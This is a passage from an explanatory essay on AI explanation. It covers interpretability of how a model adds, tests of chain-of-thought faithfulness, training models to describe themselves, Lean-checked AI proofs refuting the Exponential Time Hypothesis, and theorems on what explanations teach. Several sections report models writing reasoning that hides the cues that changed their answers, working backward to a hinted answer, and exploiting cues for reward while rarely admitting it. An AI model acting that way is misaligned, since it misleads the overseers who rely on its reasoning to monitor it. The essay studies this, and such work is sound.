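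This swap confirms that the feature affects the output, but the model could still be carrying digits, since the school method also gives a last digit of 8 for 9 + 9. A better test would be to return to 36 + 59 and insert a feature for two numbers ending in 1. If the model carried digits, the last digit would be 2 with nothing to carry, and the answer would be 82. If it used the two paths, the answer would be 92, because one path would put the sum near 92 and the other would make it end in 2.

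The case that the model did not carry therefore rests mainly on the graph, which is incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that even then it captures only a small fraction of the mechanism. So there is stronger evidence that the two paths exist than that the model did nothing else.

### Judging the reply

The reply is mostly wrong as analysis. The model used a memorized result for 6 and 9, so the first step is partly right, but the 9 in the tens place seems to have come from an estimate of the whole sum. An engineer who believed the reply and wanted to fix a wrong answer would look for a mistake in carrying the 1.

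The reply is much better as persuasion. Anyone can check the steps in a few seconds, and doing them correctly can't give 85. They support the answer in the same way that the matching invoice supported the clerk's blocking a payment. But they support only this one answer. A user who mistakes the reply for analysis may conclude that the model carries digits and will therefore be just as reliable with twenty-digit numbers, which doesn't follow.

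As teaching, the reply is a short worked example of a method that works for whole numbers of any length. It doesn't explain why the 1 moves to the next column (15 is one ten and five ones), so a child who has never seen the method might struggle to use it. A good transfer test would include sums like 478 + 256, which needs two carries. Like the angles in the modular addition network, a faithful account of the two paths would probably make a worse lesson, because the pupil would still need a way to estimate sums to within five.

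### Where the explanation comes from

One would expect this mismatch from how the model learned. Lindsey and colleagues point out that it learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add as training adjusted its weights to make its answers more accurate. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) likewise suggests that the model simulates explanations written by people but has to develop its own way of adding "in its head".

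Most writing about how to add is meant to teach, so it describes carrying. A model that predicts such texts well will describe carrying too, but learning to predict them doesn't involve checking the description against the model's activations. The model would presumably have given the same reply if it had memorized every two-digit sum.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes self-explanation as a modern continuation of MYCIN's explanation system. The purpose is similar, but MYCIN printed its actual rules, while a language model produces an explanation the same way it produces any other text. The model's explanation is closer to Wick and Thompson's reconstructed line of explanation.

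People's reports of their own mental processes can also be highly inaccurate, as Nisbett and Wilson found in classic work from 1977 that Tan cites. In admissions, for example, someone may prefer a candidate because of race and justify the choice with legitimate information. Research on implicit bias suggests that people are often unaware of such influences, so the person may believe the justification.

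A model that learns from human explanations therefore imitates writers who sometimes misdescribed their own reasoning. More accurate explanations would not solve the problem, because "I carried the 1" may be true of the person who wrote it but false of a model that writes the same words.

### Reasoning written before the answer

Claude explained its sum after giving the answer, so the explanation can't have influenced the answer. Models often write out steps first, and researchers call this text a *chain of thought*. A model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm may write that the third side is √(25 + 144) = 13 cm and then that the perimeter is 30 cm. Everything it writes becomes part of its input for the next word, so it can use the written 13 to work out the 30. Developers train *reasoning models* to write long chains of thought before they answer.

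But a model may write a step and not use it. Anthropic's researchers found that when Claude needed the square root of 0.64, features for an intermediate step, the square root of 64, were active, matching its written explanation. When it needed the cosine of a large number, Claude described a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence of one inside the model. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backward to find steps that would lead to the hinted number.

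Tracing features takes hours even for a short prompt, so most researchers measure faithfulness from the outside, by planting a cue.

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question, say with B.
2. It gets the same question with a cue added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. If the answer changes to C, the researchers count the cue as having influenced it.
4. They check whether the written reasoning mentions the cue.

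The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced answers whose reasoning mentions the cue. If a cue changes 30 answers and the reasoning mentions it for 12 of them, the rate is 40%.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they put the correct option in the same position in every example question. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked the option in that position, and accuracy on a set of tasks fell by as much as 36%. The written reasoning never mentioned the order of the options and supported whichever answer the model had picked.

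Those models had no special training in writing out their reasoning. Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* tested two models that had such training, using six kinds of cue in general-knowledge and graduate-level science questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in this study Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cues that had changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the cue tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, which is a problem because longer explanations make readers more confident.

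In another part of that study, models learned through reinforcement learning to exploit cues for reward, but they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Rewarding correct answers had improved faithfulness a little at first, but the improvement soon leveled off.

Young then ran a similar test on 12 reasoning models whose weights are public, with 498 questions and the same six categories of cue. Every cue pointed to a wrong answer. The five cues made of added text changed 10,276 answers, and another language model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the cue.

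| What the cue claimed | Answers it changed | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A tag attached to the question gives this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| The answer comes from unauthorized access to the key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

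The overall rate was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Larger models were not clearly more faithful. The reasoning mentioned stolen answers more often than a professor's opinion, perhaps because a stolen answer key is harder to pass over.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in Anthropic's. Young suggests that the new cues were more explicit, that the model may have been updated, and that the judge accepted a broader range of statements as acknowledgment. Scores also depend on the judging method. A second method, which searched for key phrases before consulting other models, gave 82.6% overall on the same texts. For one model it gave 98.9%, while the first judge gave 68.3%. Such percentages are useful for comparing models within one study but don't show how faithful written reasoning is in general.

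Users who read only a model's final answer may get a less faithful explanation than researchers who also read its reasoning. Young's rough keyword count found signs of the cue in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For the open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

### Is the text false or only incomplete?

Barez and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is not an explanation of the model. They require an explanation's steps to be sound, to affect the answer, and to disclose all relevant causes. The cue tests show reasoning that fails the last requirement, and other studies show reasoning that fails the first two. In one example, a model wrongly writes that the third side of a triangle is 16, then uses the correct value of 13 without comment, so someone following the written steps would get a different answer from the model's.

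In another example, researchers delete the step "144 = 12 × 12" and the model still says that the square root of 144 is 12. The model might still have used the written step when it was there, because, as Barez and colleagues describe, networks often have several routes to a result, and one takes over when another fails. These multiple routes do support their broader argument that a transformer does many things in parallel but a text can describe only one thing after another.

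*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret the model. Its November 2026 version puts the share at 21.7%, counting papers whose methods or safety arguments would fail if the text were unfaithful. It still recommends using written reasoning to communicate with people and monitor models, but with a separate check that the reasoning is faithful before anyone uses it to interpret a model.

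Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that leaving out a cue makes a text incomplete but not false. On three small models, the cue test classified at least 80% of the texts as unfaithful. When the researchers replaced the reasoning in those texts with three dots, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, so the reasoning had affected those answers.

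They also separated two routes by which a cue can affect the answer. Let p(question, reasoning) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer when it sees a certain version of the question followed by a certain reasoning text. Then

direct effect = p(with cue, original reasoning) − p(without cue, original reasoning)

indirect effect = p(without cue, cued reasoning) − p(without cue, original reasoning),

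where "cued reasoning" is what the model wrote when the cue was present. Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 10% with no cue anywhere. Adding the cue but keeping the original reasoning raises it to 25%, a direct effect of 15 points. Removing the cue but putting in the cued reasoning raises it to 40%, an indirect effect of 30 points. With the professor's opinion as the cue, Zaman and Srivastava found a clear indirect effect for all three models on all three sets of questions, even though the texts did not mention the professor.

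This is good evidence that the text is part of the process that leads to the answer, but it doesn't make the text a good explanation of why the answer changed. If the reasoning passes on the professor's influence without mentioning the professor, the reader gets a different reason from the one that changed the answer.

Their other main argument is that the models can mention the cue if they get more attempts. For one model, the chance that at least one of 16 texts mentioned the professor was close to 90%. But a 13% chance per text is enough to produce that result, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is about 89%, and a user normally reads only one text. For the other two models, the chance stayed below 50%, and for less obvious cues, more attempts made little difference.

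A stronger defense of written reasoning is that a model may need it to do the task. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can carry out before producing a word. It can add 36 and 59 within that limit, but a long calculation may require it to write down intermediate results and read them back. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that thinking out loud makes models more capable and moves more of the relevant computation into language.

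If a model depends on its written reasoning, changing an intermediate result should change the answer. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) describes how researchers use task difficulty and edits to the steps to detect this dependence. It adds that a model that depends on its text may still do other relevant things that it doesn't write down. Better performance with the text isn't enough to show that the model depends on its content. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained for the purpose solved more problems after a row of meaningless dots, apparently because the dots gave them room for more computation.

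The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. A model can use a cue such as "the professor thinks it's C" with almost no computation, so it can do so without writing about it. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes many steps, which the model is more likely to write out. Written reasoning is therefore likely to be more informative about long calculations than about simple influences on a decision, including harmful ones such as a bias against applicants from a certain postal district.

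Planted cues are also artificial, but unfaithful reasoning occurs without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for inconsistencies, such as a model that gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifies it with a different argument each time. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

### Training a model to describe itself

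If models explain badly because they learned from people's explanations, an obvious remedy is to train them on explanations of models. This training requires correct answers, which *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) took from three existing methods of analysis.

The first kind of answer describes what activates an internal feature. If a feature responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", the right description might be "city names". The second kind describes how changing the target model's activations affects its answer. The researchers give the model "Paris is the capital of", replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of", and record whether its answer changes from France to Italy. For the third kind, they add a hint to a multiple-choice question and record whether the model's answer changes when they remove the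 hint.

They then trained a copy of the model to predict these results. To ask about an activation, they inserted it into the copy's input as if it were a word. For comparison, they also trained a different model on the same data. They counted an answer as correct only if it stated both whether the output would change and what it would be.

| Exact answers about Qwen3-8B | Changed activations | Removed hints |
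|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The untrained model was very bad at predicting whether removing the hint would change its answer. It predicted a change in only 8.6% of cases, but the answer changed in about half.

The quality of the ground truth differs between the three tasks. The outcomes of changing activations and removing hints are measured, so a prediction about them is right or wrong. The reference descriptions of features come from an automated search for the wording that best predicts when a feature is active, and they can be too broad or too narrow. When Li and colleagues scored descriptions by how well they predicted a feature's activity, the trained model's descriptions scored slightly higher than the reference descriptions it had learned from.

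All three tasks are also much narrower than answering the question "How did you get 95?" A model trained on them could perhaps predict how replacing an activation changes a sum, but it hasn't learned to combine many such facts into an account of two paths.

Li and colleagues take the gap between the first two rows of the table as evidence of *privileged access*, meaning that a model can use its own internals to explain itself better than another model can. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) objects that the gap follows from the architecture, because a copy of the model already works with activations in the same format, while a different model has to learn to translate them.

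Some of Li's results fit this objection. On feature descriptions, the sister model Llama-3-8B explained Llama-3.1-8B as well as Llama-3.1-8B explained itself. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9 out of 100 when it started with a random translation of the activations and 74.1 when the researchers had trained the translation beforehand, compared with 76.2 for Llama-3.1-8B explaining itself. A shared format is still useful because it reduces the number of training examples needed, but it is not much like a person looking inward.

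In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used ground truth from more natural cases. They collected examples of odd behavior from ordinary prompts, then had an AI agent edit the prompts to find the cause. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B read a short program and, in 26 of 30 attempts, misstated the range of numbers the program could produce. The program's two parameters were called "max" and "min", but the numbers could go above "max". With a "max" of 10 and a "min" of 2, they ran from 2 to 11. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made the error once in 30 attempts.

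The researchers then trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether a given edit would change their behavior. The models improved substantially, even on planted hints, which were not in the training data. But a second model given the same training on the first model's behavior predicted that behavior just as well as the first did, so there was no sign of privileged access. The predictions were also about outputs, so they test understanding of g and not of the mechanism.

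Training the models to write explanations in their own words worked less well. Karvonen and colleagues had other models use the explanations to predict the effects of further edits. Weak predictors improved, but strong predictors did worse because the explanations contained specific, confident claims about what would change the behavior, and those claims were often wrong.

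## Machine-checked proofs that convince before they teach

Readers have few ways to check what a language model reports about its own workings, but a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof that a model writes in a suitable language. Such a proof can give people an excellent reason to believe a theorem before anyone understands why it is true.

### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language for definitions, theorems and proofs. Its kernel, a small program, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier theorems. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends also printing the list of axioms a theorem depends on. Three standard axioms are harmless, but an entry called "sorryAx" means the author left a gap somewhere.

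These proofs can be longer than anyone would want to read. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover* describes one with 33,087 lines. A person who can't follow a single line still has good reason to believe the theorem, because a proof with a wrong step would almost certainly fail the check. Like the clerk's matching invoice, a Lean proof is a reason that users can check for themselves. In terms of appropriate reliance, the probability that a user accepts a wrong answer, P(accept | wrong), is close to zero.

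Training a model to pass this check is also much safer than training it to win people's approval, which made wrong answers more convincing in Wen and colleagues' experiment. A model trained against the kernel can improve only by writing correct proofs, unless it finds a bug in the checker or a loophole in the theorem's wording. The Lean Language Reference accounts for that possibility by grouping unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious code. For high-risk cases, it recommends writing the theorem statement separately in a trusted environment and using a tool to confirm that the proof establishes exactly that statement.

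A person still has to read the theorem's statement. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* gives an example named "primes_are_odd", which states that if p is a prime number and p = 4, then p is odd. Lean accepts the proof because no number meets both conditions, so the theorem has no counterexample. A faithful version would state that every prime greater than 2 is odd. Someone who wants to rely on a Lean proof can skip the 33,000 lines of reasoning, but still has to read the definitions and the few lines that state the theorem.

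### The end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The 3-SAT problem has n on/off switches and a list of rules, each involving at most three switches, such as "switch 4 is off, or switch 7 is on, or switch 9 is on". The task is to decide whether some setting of the switches obeys every rule. Trying every setting takes about 2ⁿ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn). This is called the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), and researchers then used it in hundreds of papers to argue that other problems are hard.

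On October 26, 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated refutation, and Anthropic published its own soon afterward. OpenAI's algorithm even counts the settings that obey all the rules. Apart from a factor that grows much more slowly, its running time is

2^(O(n log log n / √log n)).

The O notation omits a constant. If that constant were 1, the exponent would be about 0.71n for a million switches, 0.36n for 10¹⁰⁰ and 0.07n for 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. The fraction in front of n keeps falling toward zero, so no fixed c can be right.

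*OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* (Enter.co) reports that the model found the proof on October 16 and Lean verified it the next day. The theorem that Lean checked is slightly weaker than the one in the manuscript. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the checked theorem's exponent contains (log log n)² where the manuscript has log log n. The fraction with the squared term also falls to zero, so the checked theorem is enough to refute ETH, but it does not support the manuscript's sharper bound.

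Two days after the announcement, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that he had not verified the proof himself but that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was false. This was reasonable, since a Lean proof and a second refutation were available, but it also shows that people can be convinced of a result well before they understand it. Impagliazzo was uneasy about that. The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions* reports that he would have preferred a human discoverer who could explain their thinking.

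### Proofs that explain

Philosophers and educators made a related distinction long before AI wrote proofs. In *Some Pedagogical Aspects of Proof* (1990), Hanna separates proofs that show only that a theorem is true from proofs that also show why. A standard example is the formula for adding the whole numbers from 1 to n, which is n(n + 1)/2.

Lean would accept either of two proofs that 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2. The first shows that the formula works for n = 1 and that, if it works for some n, it also works for n + 1. A student who reads this proof doesn't learn where the formula came from. In the second, we write the numbers forward and, underneath, backward. Each of the n columns adds up to n + 1, so the two rows together come to n(n + 1), and one row is half of that. A student who has seen the second proof can also add 3 + 7 + 11 + … + 39. There are ten columns that each add up to 42,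 so the sum is 10 × 42 ÷ 2 = 210. The first proof doesn't help with this sum, because it needs the formula in advance.

Steiner's *Mathematical Explanation* (1978) gives a test for telling such proofs apart. An explanatory proof visibly depends on a characteristic property of the objects in the theorem. If we change the property and keep the idea of the proof, we get a related theorem. In the example, the property is that the numbers are evenly spaced, and changing the spacing from 1 to 4 gives the new sum.

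Explanation in this sense belongs with teaching because it concerns the mathematics (the task function f). A proof can explain a theorem perfectly without revealing anything about the network that wrote it.

### What people could do with the result

The refutation is an algorithm for 3-SAT, but nobody will solve a real puzzle with it. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, calculate that if the hidden constant were 3, the general bound would improve on trying every setting only for puzzles with more than about 10¹²⁶ switches, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Mathematicians can instead hope to learn the technique and use it on other problems.

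Some of the follow-up work needed only the theorem. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) turns any fast algorithm for 3-SAT into one for Cluster Editing. The goal in that problem is to change as few links in a network as possible so that it splits into separate groups whose members are all linked to each other. The paper's argument doesn't depend on how the 3-SAT algorithm works. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, rescued many of the old hardness results by returning to a weaker hypothesis from 1990. That hypothesis rules out running times such as 2^(n^0.99) for 3-SAT, which the new algorithms don't achieve. To use it, they needed to know only how fast the new algorithms are.

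Other work needed the technique. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) puts integer tables into Anthropic's procedure to count, for every number j, the settings that obey exactly j rules. This is close to what Steiner had in mind, because changing one ingredient while keeping the idea produces a different theorem.

The theorem alone is also not enough for some problems. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) considers problems in which the chosen points of a network must be connected to each other. The natural translation into switches uses about n log n switches for n points. With that many switches, the new bound has an exponent of roughly n × √log n × log log n, which is more than n, so trying every set of points would be faster. Anyone who wants to adapt the algorithm to such problems has to know why it works.

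### What the simplifiers did

By the time Fortnow wrote, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs that didn't aim for the best bound. Fortnow recommends starting with O'Donnell's.

Dias and Lima explain one of OpenAI's two algorithms with an example small enough to do by hand. It has three switches and two rules, "1 or 2" and "2 or 3". Each rule scores 1 if a setting obeys it and 0 if not. Multiplying the two scores for each of the eight settings and adding up the results gives 5, the number of settings that obey both rules. With thousands of switches this would take far too long, so it would help to split the puzzle into parts and count each separately. The rules in this example can't be separated because they share switch 2.

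The trick is to rewrite the second rule so that it reads a blend in place of switch 2:

(1 − T) × switch 2 + T × switch 3.

At T = 0 this is the original puzzle. When switch 3 is on, the second rule always scores 1, and three settings of the other two switches satisfy the first rule, which adds 3 to the total. When switch 3 is off, the second rule scores 1 − T if switch 2 is on and 0 otherwise. Switch 2 is on in two settings, which adds 2(1 − T). The total is therefore 5 − 2T, which is linear in T.

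At T = 1, the second rule depends only on switch 3, so the puzzle splits into two separate parts. Switches 1 and 2 have three good settings and switch 3 has one, so the total at T = 1 is 3 × 1 = 3. The slope of the line is −2, so going back from T = 1 to T = 0 gives 3 + 2 = 5, the right count. The real algorithm does this with a curve instead of a line. It uses only a few values of T, so at each one it also needs the slope, the rate at which the slope changes, and so on. Calculating these rates takes most of the computation.

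Lean could not have provided this explanation, because checking a proof doesn't involve deciding which of its steps matter. Dias and Lima separated the essential parts of a sixty-page proof from the engineering. They also found a limit to the technique. In a large puzzle, each link between parts has a weight that starts at 1 and must fall to 0 for the link to disappear. A polynomial can reach 0 at only a few values of T. From this they proved that the version of the method in the example needs time of at least 2^(c√n) on typical random puzzles. A student of the technique would want to know this limit, as a medical student needs to know when to break the tetracycline rule.

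A month after the announcement, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page elementary refutation. In a statement quoted by Cook (2026) in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, they said they had used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem and to explore definitions and proofs, but that the main ideas behind the constructions were their own.

### The cheapest network

The division of labor could also be reversed, as in a hypothetical example about minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest way to connect a set of points. If four villages could be joined by cables AB, BC, CD, AC and BD, costing 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the cheapest network would be AB, BC and CD, at a cost of 6. Now suppose that an AI model comes up with a faster way to find such networks, and that researchers verify, simplify and clarify the proof before publishing the method.

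The people who vouched for this proof would also have reworked it for readers before publishing it. With ETH, the machine check came first, and other people did most of the explaining afterward. Either order can justify belief in the result, but a mathematician looking for a technique would rather start with a paper that someone has already simplified.

The proof does not show how the network found it in either case. Even if the researchers in the example reported which ideas came from the AI, this would not reveal what happened inside the model. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams, who are examining OpenAI's refutation, asked for all the raw data, and Enter.co reports that the company agreed to publish it. The data could show which approaches the model tried and dropped, but any written reasoning in it could be as incomplete as other chains of thought. Simplifying a proof makes it an even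 worse record of its discovery. O'Donnell's version is better for learning partly because it leaves out things the model did.

### Can experts get a method out of any correct proof?

Someone might object that this separation is only temporary. A correct proof contains every step, so experts can study it until they learn the method, and the same text then both convinces and teaches them. Events in 2026 support this objection. The first simpler proofs of the ETH result took two days. Earlier in the year, an OpenAI model had disproved a claim mathematicians had believed for 80 years, and within days a team used the same technique to settle another open question, as Onlinekhabar's *एआईले गणितज्ञहरूको दुई वर्षको मेहनत पाँच दिनमै ‘स्कुप’ गरिदियो* (2026) reports.

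But the simplifiers did much more than read the proofs. O'Donnell and Kintali accepted a weaker bound, Dias and Lima invented an example and proved new limits, and Mazor and Pass devised their own constructions. If extracting the method from a proof requires new mathematics, readers could not have learned the method just by reading the proof.

In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours on a manuscript by Johan Håstad as a new graduate student in 1985, until he felt he had checked every step. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind the proof, he had none. He had in effect checked the proof as Lean would, which gave him good reason to believe the result but not enough understanding to teach it. He understood the result only years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof of it. He gave up on fully understanding the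 proofs of some other famous theorems, although he had heard the authors explain them.

Thurston describes the same problem from the author's side in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994). Early in his career he proved a series of strong theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers. Other mathematicians then left the subject. His papers gave them correct answers but not his way of thinking, and he came to believe they had wanted understanding. In later work he put much more effort into explaining how he thought.

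In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved with a computer that four colors are enough for any map. Geekweek's *Algorytm rozwiązał słynną zagadkę po 174 latach. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* attributes the controversy over the proof to doubt, because nobody could check the thousands of computer verifications by hand. A proof checker can deal with that doubt, but Thurston, who measures progress by how far mathematicians advance human understanding, thought that doubt had little to do with the controversy. He thought people wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true.

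A weaker form of the objection may well be right. Perhaps some expert, given enough time and help from AI, can find a method behind any correct proof. The proof would then be good material for a lesson, as AlphaZero's moves were for the grandmasters, but somebody would still have to prepare the lesson and confirm with a transfer test that it works. ETH was famous enough to attract leading researchers within hours, but few of the more than 700 papers that OpenAI released at once on October 6 will get that kind of attention. Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*, compared the ETH news to another course at an endless buffet, served while people were still struggling to digest the earlier ones. According to SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*, the researchers examining OpenAI's refutation ask in an open letter how the field should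 reward the people who check and explain what AI produces.

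## Whether one kind of explanation can serve another purpose

A machine-checked proof can convince people that a theorem is true, but someone still has to turn it into a lesson. If analysis could also persuade and teach, it would save a lot of work. A person who knew how a network reaches its answers might also know when to accept them, and might learn to solve the problems alone. Chen and colleagues prove that this is impossible under certain conditions, but real explanations and real readers often don't meet those conditions.

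### The alien and the word "basketball"

The proof is about what a reader can learn from an explanation, so it must account for what the reader already knows. Chen and colleagues call any knowledge relevant to the task *task-specific intuitions*, which may be wrong. For someone diagnosing prostate cancer, these include where the prostate is and how dark areas relate to tumors.

The argument has four premises.

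1. The explanation comes from the network alone. Common methods highlight influential words, fit a simple approximation or search for counterfactuals, and all of them examine only g.
2. The reader has no intuitions about the task.
3. The network's answer is the best it can give, so nothing else inside g would improve it.
4. The reader can see the answer and has to judge only the case at hand.

In a discovery task, people don't already know the right answers. A reader with no intuitions has only the network to go on. The network provides nothing better than its answer, and the explanation adds nothing from outside the network, so the reader does best to copy the answer, with or without an explanation. This is Theorem 2: when people can see the network's answer, an explanation derived only from g cannot improve their understanding of f or z beyond what the answer already gives them. In an emulation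 task, the explanation is useless because the reader already knows the right answer and can compare it with the network's to see whether the network is wrong.

Theorem 1 applies when the answer is hidden. An explanation can then improve people's understanding of g by helping them guess the output. A corollary is that, in discovery tasks, people and a network together cannot outperform both people alone and the network alone without further assumptions about people's intuitions. For example, a reader who can only copy the network will get the same score as the network.

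Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an alien who understands no human language and has to sort texts by topic. The explanation highlights "basketball" in a text that the network has labeled as sports. The alien learns that the network associates this string with the sports label, but not what sports are or whether the network is right about this text.

The theorems limit how high a reader who uses information perfectly can score. In some experiments, explanations made people more accurate by leading them to accept more advice. Those results are compatible with the theorems as long as people only got closer to the score they would have had by copying the advice.

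### Guessing what the network will answer

Researchers test the understanding described in Theorem 1 by measuring simulatability, or how well people predict the network's answer without seeing it. Chen and colleagues also list less direct measures, such as asking people which feature influences the network most or least.

High simulatability can be misleading if the network is good at something people are also good at. Suppose a network correctly identifies 90% of photographs of cats and dogs. Someone who has never seen an explanation can predict 90% of the network's outputs by naming the animal in each photograph. An explanation that raised this to 92% would add little, although 92% sounds impressive. Researchers can avoid the problem by including many photographs that the network gets wrong, or by comparing the result with that of people who had no explanation.

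In a discovery task, people who can simulate the network can also give its answers when it is switched off, and those answers are often right.

### From one case to the next

The premise that the reader sees the answer and judges a single case doesn't hold in a transfer test, where the reader labels new cases without seeing the answers. Suppose the alien gets 100 new articles, 50 of them about sports. The string "basketball" occurs in 20 of the sports articles and one of the others. If the alien labels the articles containing that string as sports and the rest as something else, it gets 20 + 49 = 69 right, compared with about 50 by guessing.

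By the usual measure, then, the alien has improved at f, although it still doesn't know what a sport is. It might have found the same pattern from the network's labels alone, but the highlighting made it visible. This doesn't contradict Theorem 2, which compares readers who see the answer with readers who see the answer and an explanation, but it limits what the theorem implies about teaching. Analysis can teach people part of a task even if they have no intuitions about it, as long as g resembles f and they can carry out what they learn.

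Chen and colleagues discuss lasting understanding of this kind in an appendix. They conclude that showing people predictions can change their understanding of g, but that without intuitions their understanding of f and z cannot go beyond what is in g. A pupil who starts well below the network's level can still improve a lot within that limit. It matters most to a pupil who wants to outperform the network or find its mistakes.

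### Information from outside the network

An explanation can include information from outside the network. Chen and colleagues recommend including information about f and z. For the hotel reviews, one could tell readers that the model is right 90% of the time when "Chicago" is an important feature.

Such figures could help even the alien. In a constructed example, "Chicago" is the main reason for 80 of a model's 100 answers, and 72 of those are right. "Parking" is the main reason for the other 20, and only 8 of those are right, so the model gets 80 right in total. A reader who accepts every "Chicago" answer and reverses every "parking" answer gets 72 + 12 = 84 right, without knowing what either word means. The four extra correct answers depend on someone having checked the model against reviews whose origin was known. The reader's advantage may not last, though, because a developer with the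 same figures could program the model to reverse the "parking" answers itself.

Even if the network's answer is the best it can give, a reader can still learn more about how likely it is to be wrong. A network that answers "fake" may have given that label a probability of 51% or 99%. Suppose it is right 55% of the time on doubtful cases and 95% of the time on confident ones, with equal numbers of each. A reader who sees only the labels should put the chance of an error at 25%. A reader who also sees the probability can change this to 45% or 5%. Neither reader can improve on the answer, so the premise still holds, but the second has a better estimate of z, which is valuable if doubtful cases can go to a specialist. Chen and colleagues mostly treat f, g and z as definite functions, which leaves out the difference between a doubtful error and a confident one.

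The premise is even less plausible for richer outputs. A chess program's move doesn't show the continuations the program searched, and a grandmaster may learn more from those than from the move.

### What readers bring

Most readers have intuitions about the task, and Chen and colleagues describe two ways in which these can make an explanation informative about z. A reader can judge *relevance*, whether the network used information that ought to matter, and *mechanism*, whether it used that information in a sensible way. If an explanation attributes a prediction of reoffending to the defendant's good education, the reader may suspect an error, since education usually goes with less reoffending. Debugging depends on this kind of knowledge. Developers know the right answer and use the explanation to see what the network did to miss it.

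To test how intuitions affect people's agreement with a model, Chen and colleagues recruited 242 people in the United States. Each participant judged whether the people in eight invented profiles earned more or less than $50,000 a year. Half the profiles described people aged 23 to 26 with a master's degree, and half described people aged 46 to 49 who had only been to middle school. Participants saw a prediction and were told whether age or education had supposedly mattered more. No real model made the predictions, so the researchers could combine predictions and explanations as they liked.

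For 106 of the participants, the labels read "feature A" and "feature B", which took away most of their intuitions. They agreed with 70.64% of the predictions, compared with 54.32% for the 136 who saw the real labels. The 54.32% is about what one would expect from people who ignored the predictions, because half of the predictions contradicted the view that education matters more than age. The 70.64% is well below the 100% that a reader with no intuitions should reach according to the theory. Perhaps some people guessed what the features meant, or didn't trust the model.

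Of the people who saw real labels, 70 believed that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. The researchers analyzed these 70 people's answers separately.

| Predicted income | Highlighted feature | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| High for the master's degree, low for middle school | Education | 90.71% |
| The same | Age | 83.57% |
| Low for the master's degree, high for middle school | Age | 25.00% |
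| The same | Education | 22.14% |

The important comparison is between the first two rows, where the predictions are the same, so the difference of about seven points (p = 0.017) must come from the explanation. The much larger drop to the bottom rows would appear even if nobody had looked at the highlighting, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the predictions there contradict what the participants already believed.

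Chen and colleagues state that these experiments do not directly substantiate the theorems, but offer the results as supporting evidence that researchers can predict an explanation's effect once they have spelled out what readers believe. That seems right, but the experiments measured agreement with the prediction, not accuracy. The results show that people accept a prediction more readily when its explanation matches their beliefs, and whether this helps them depends on whether those beliefs are true.

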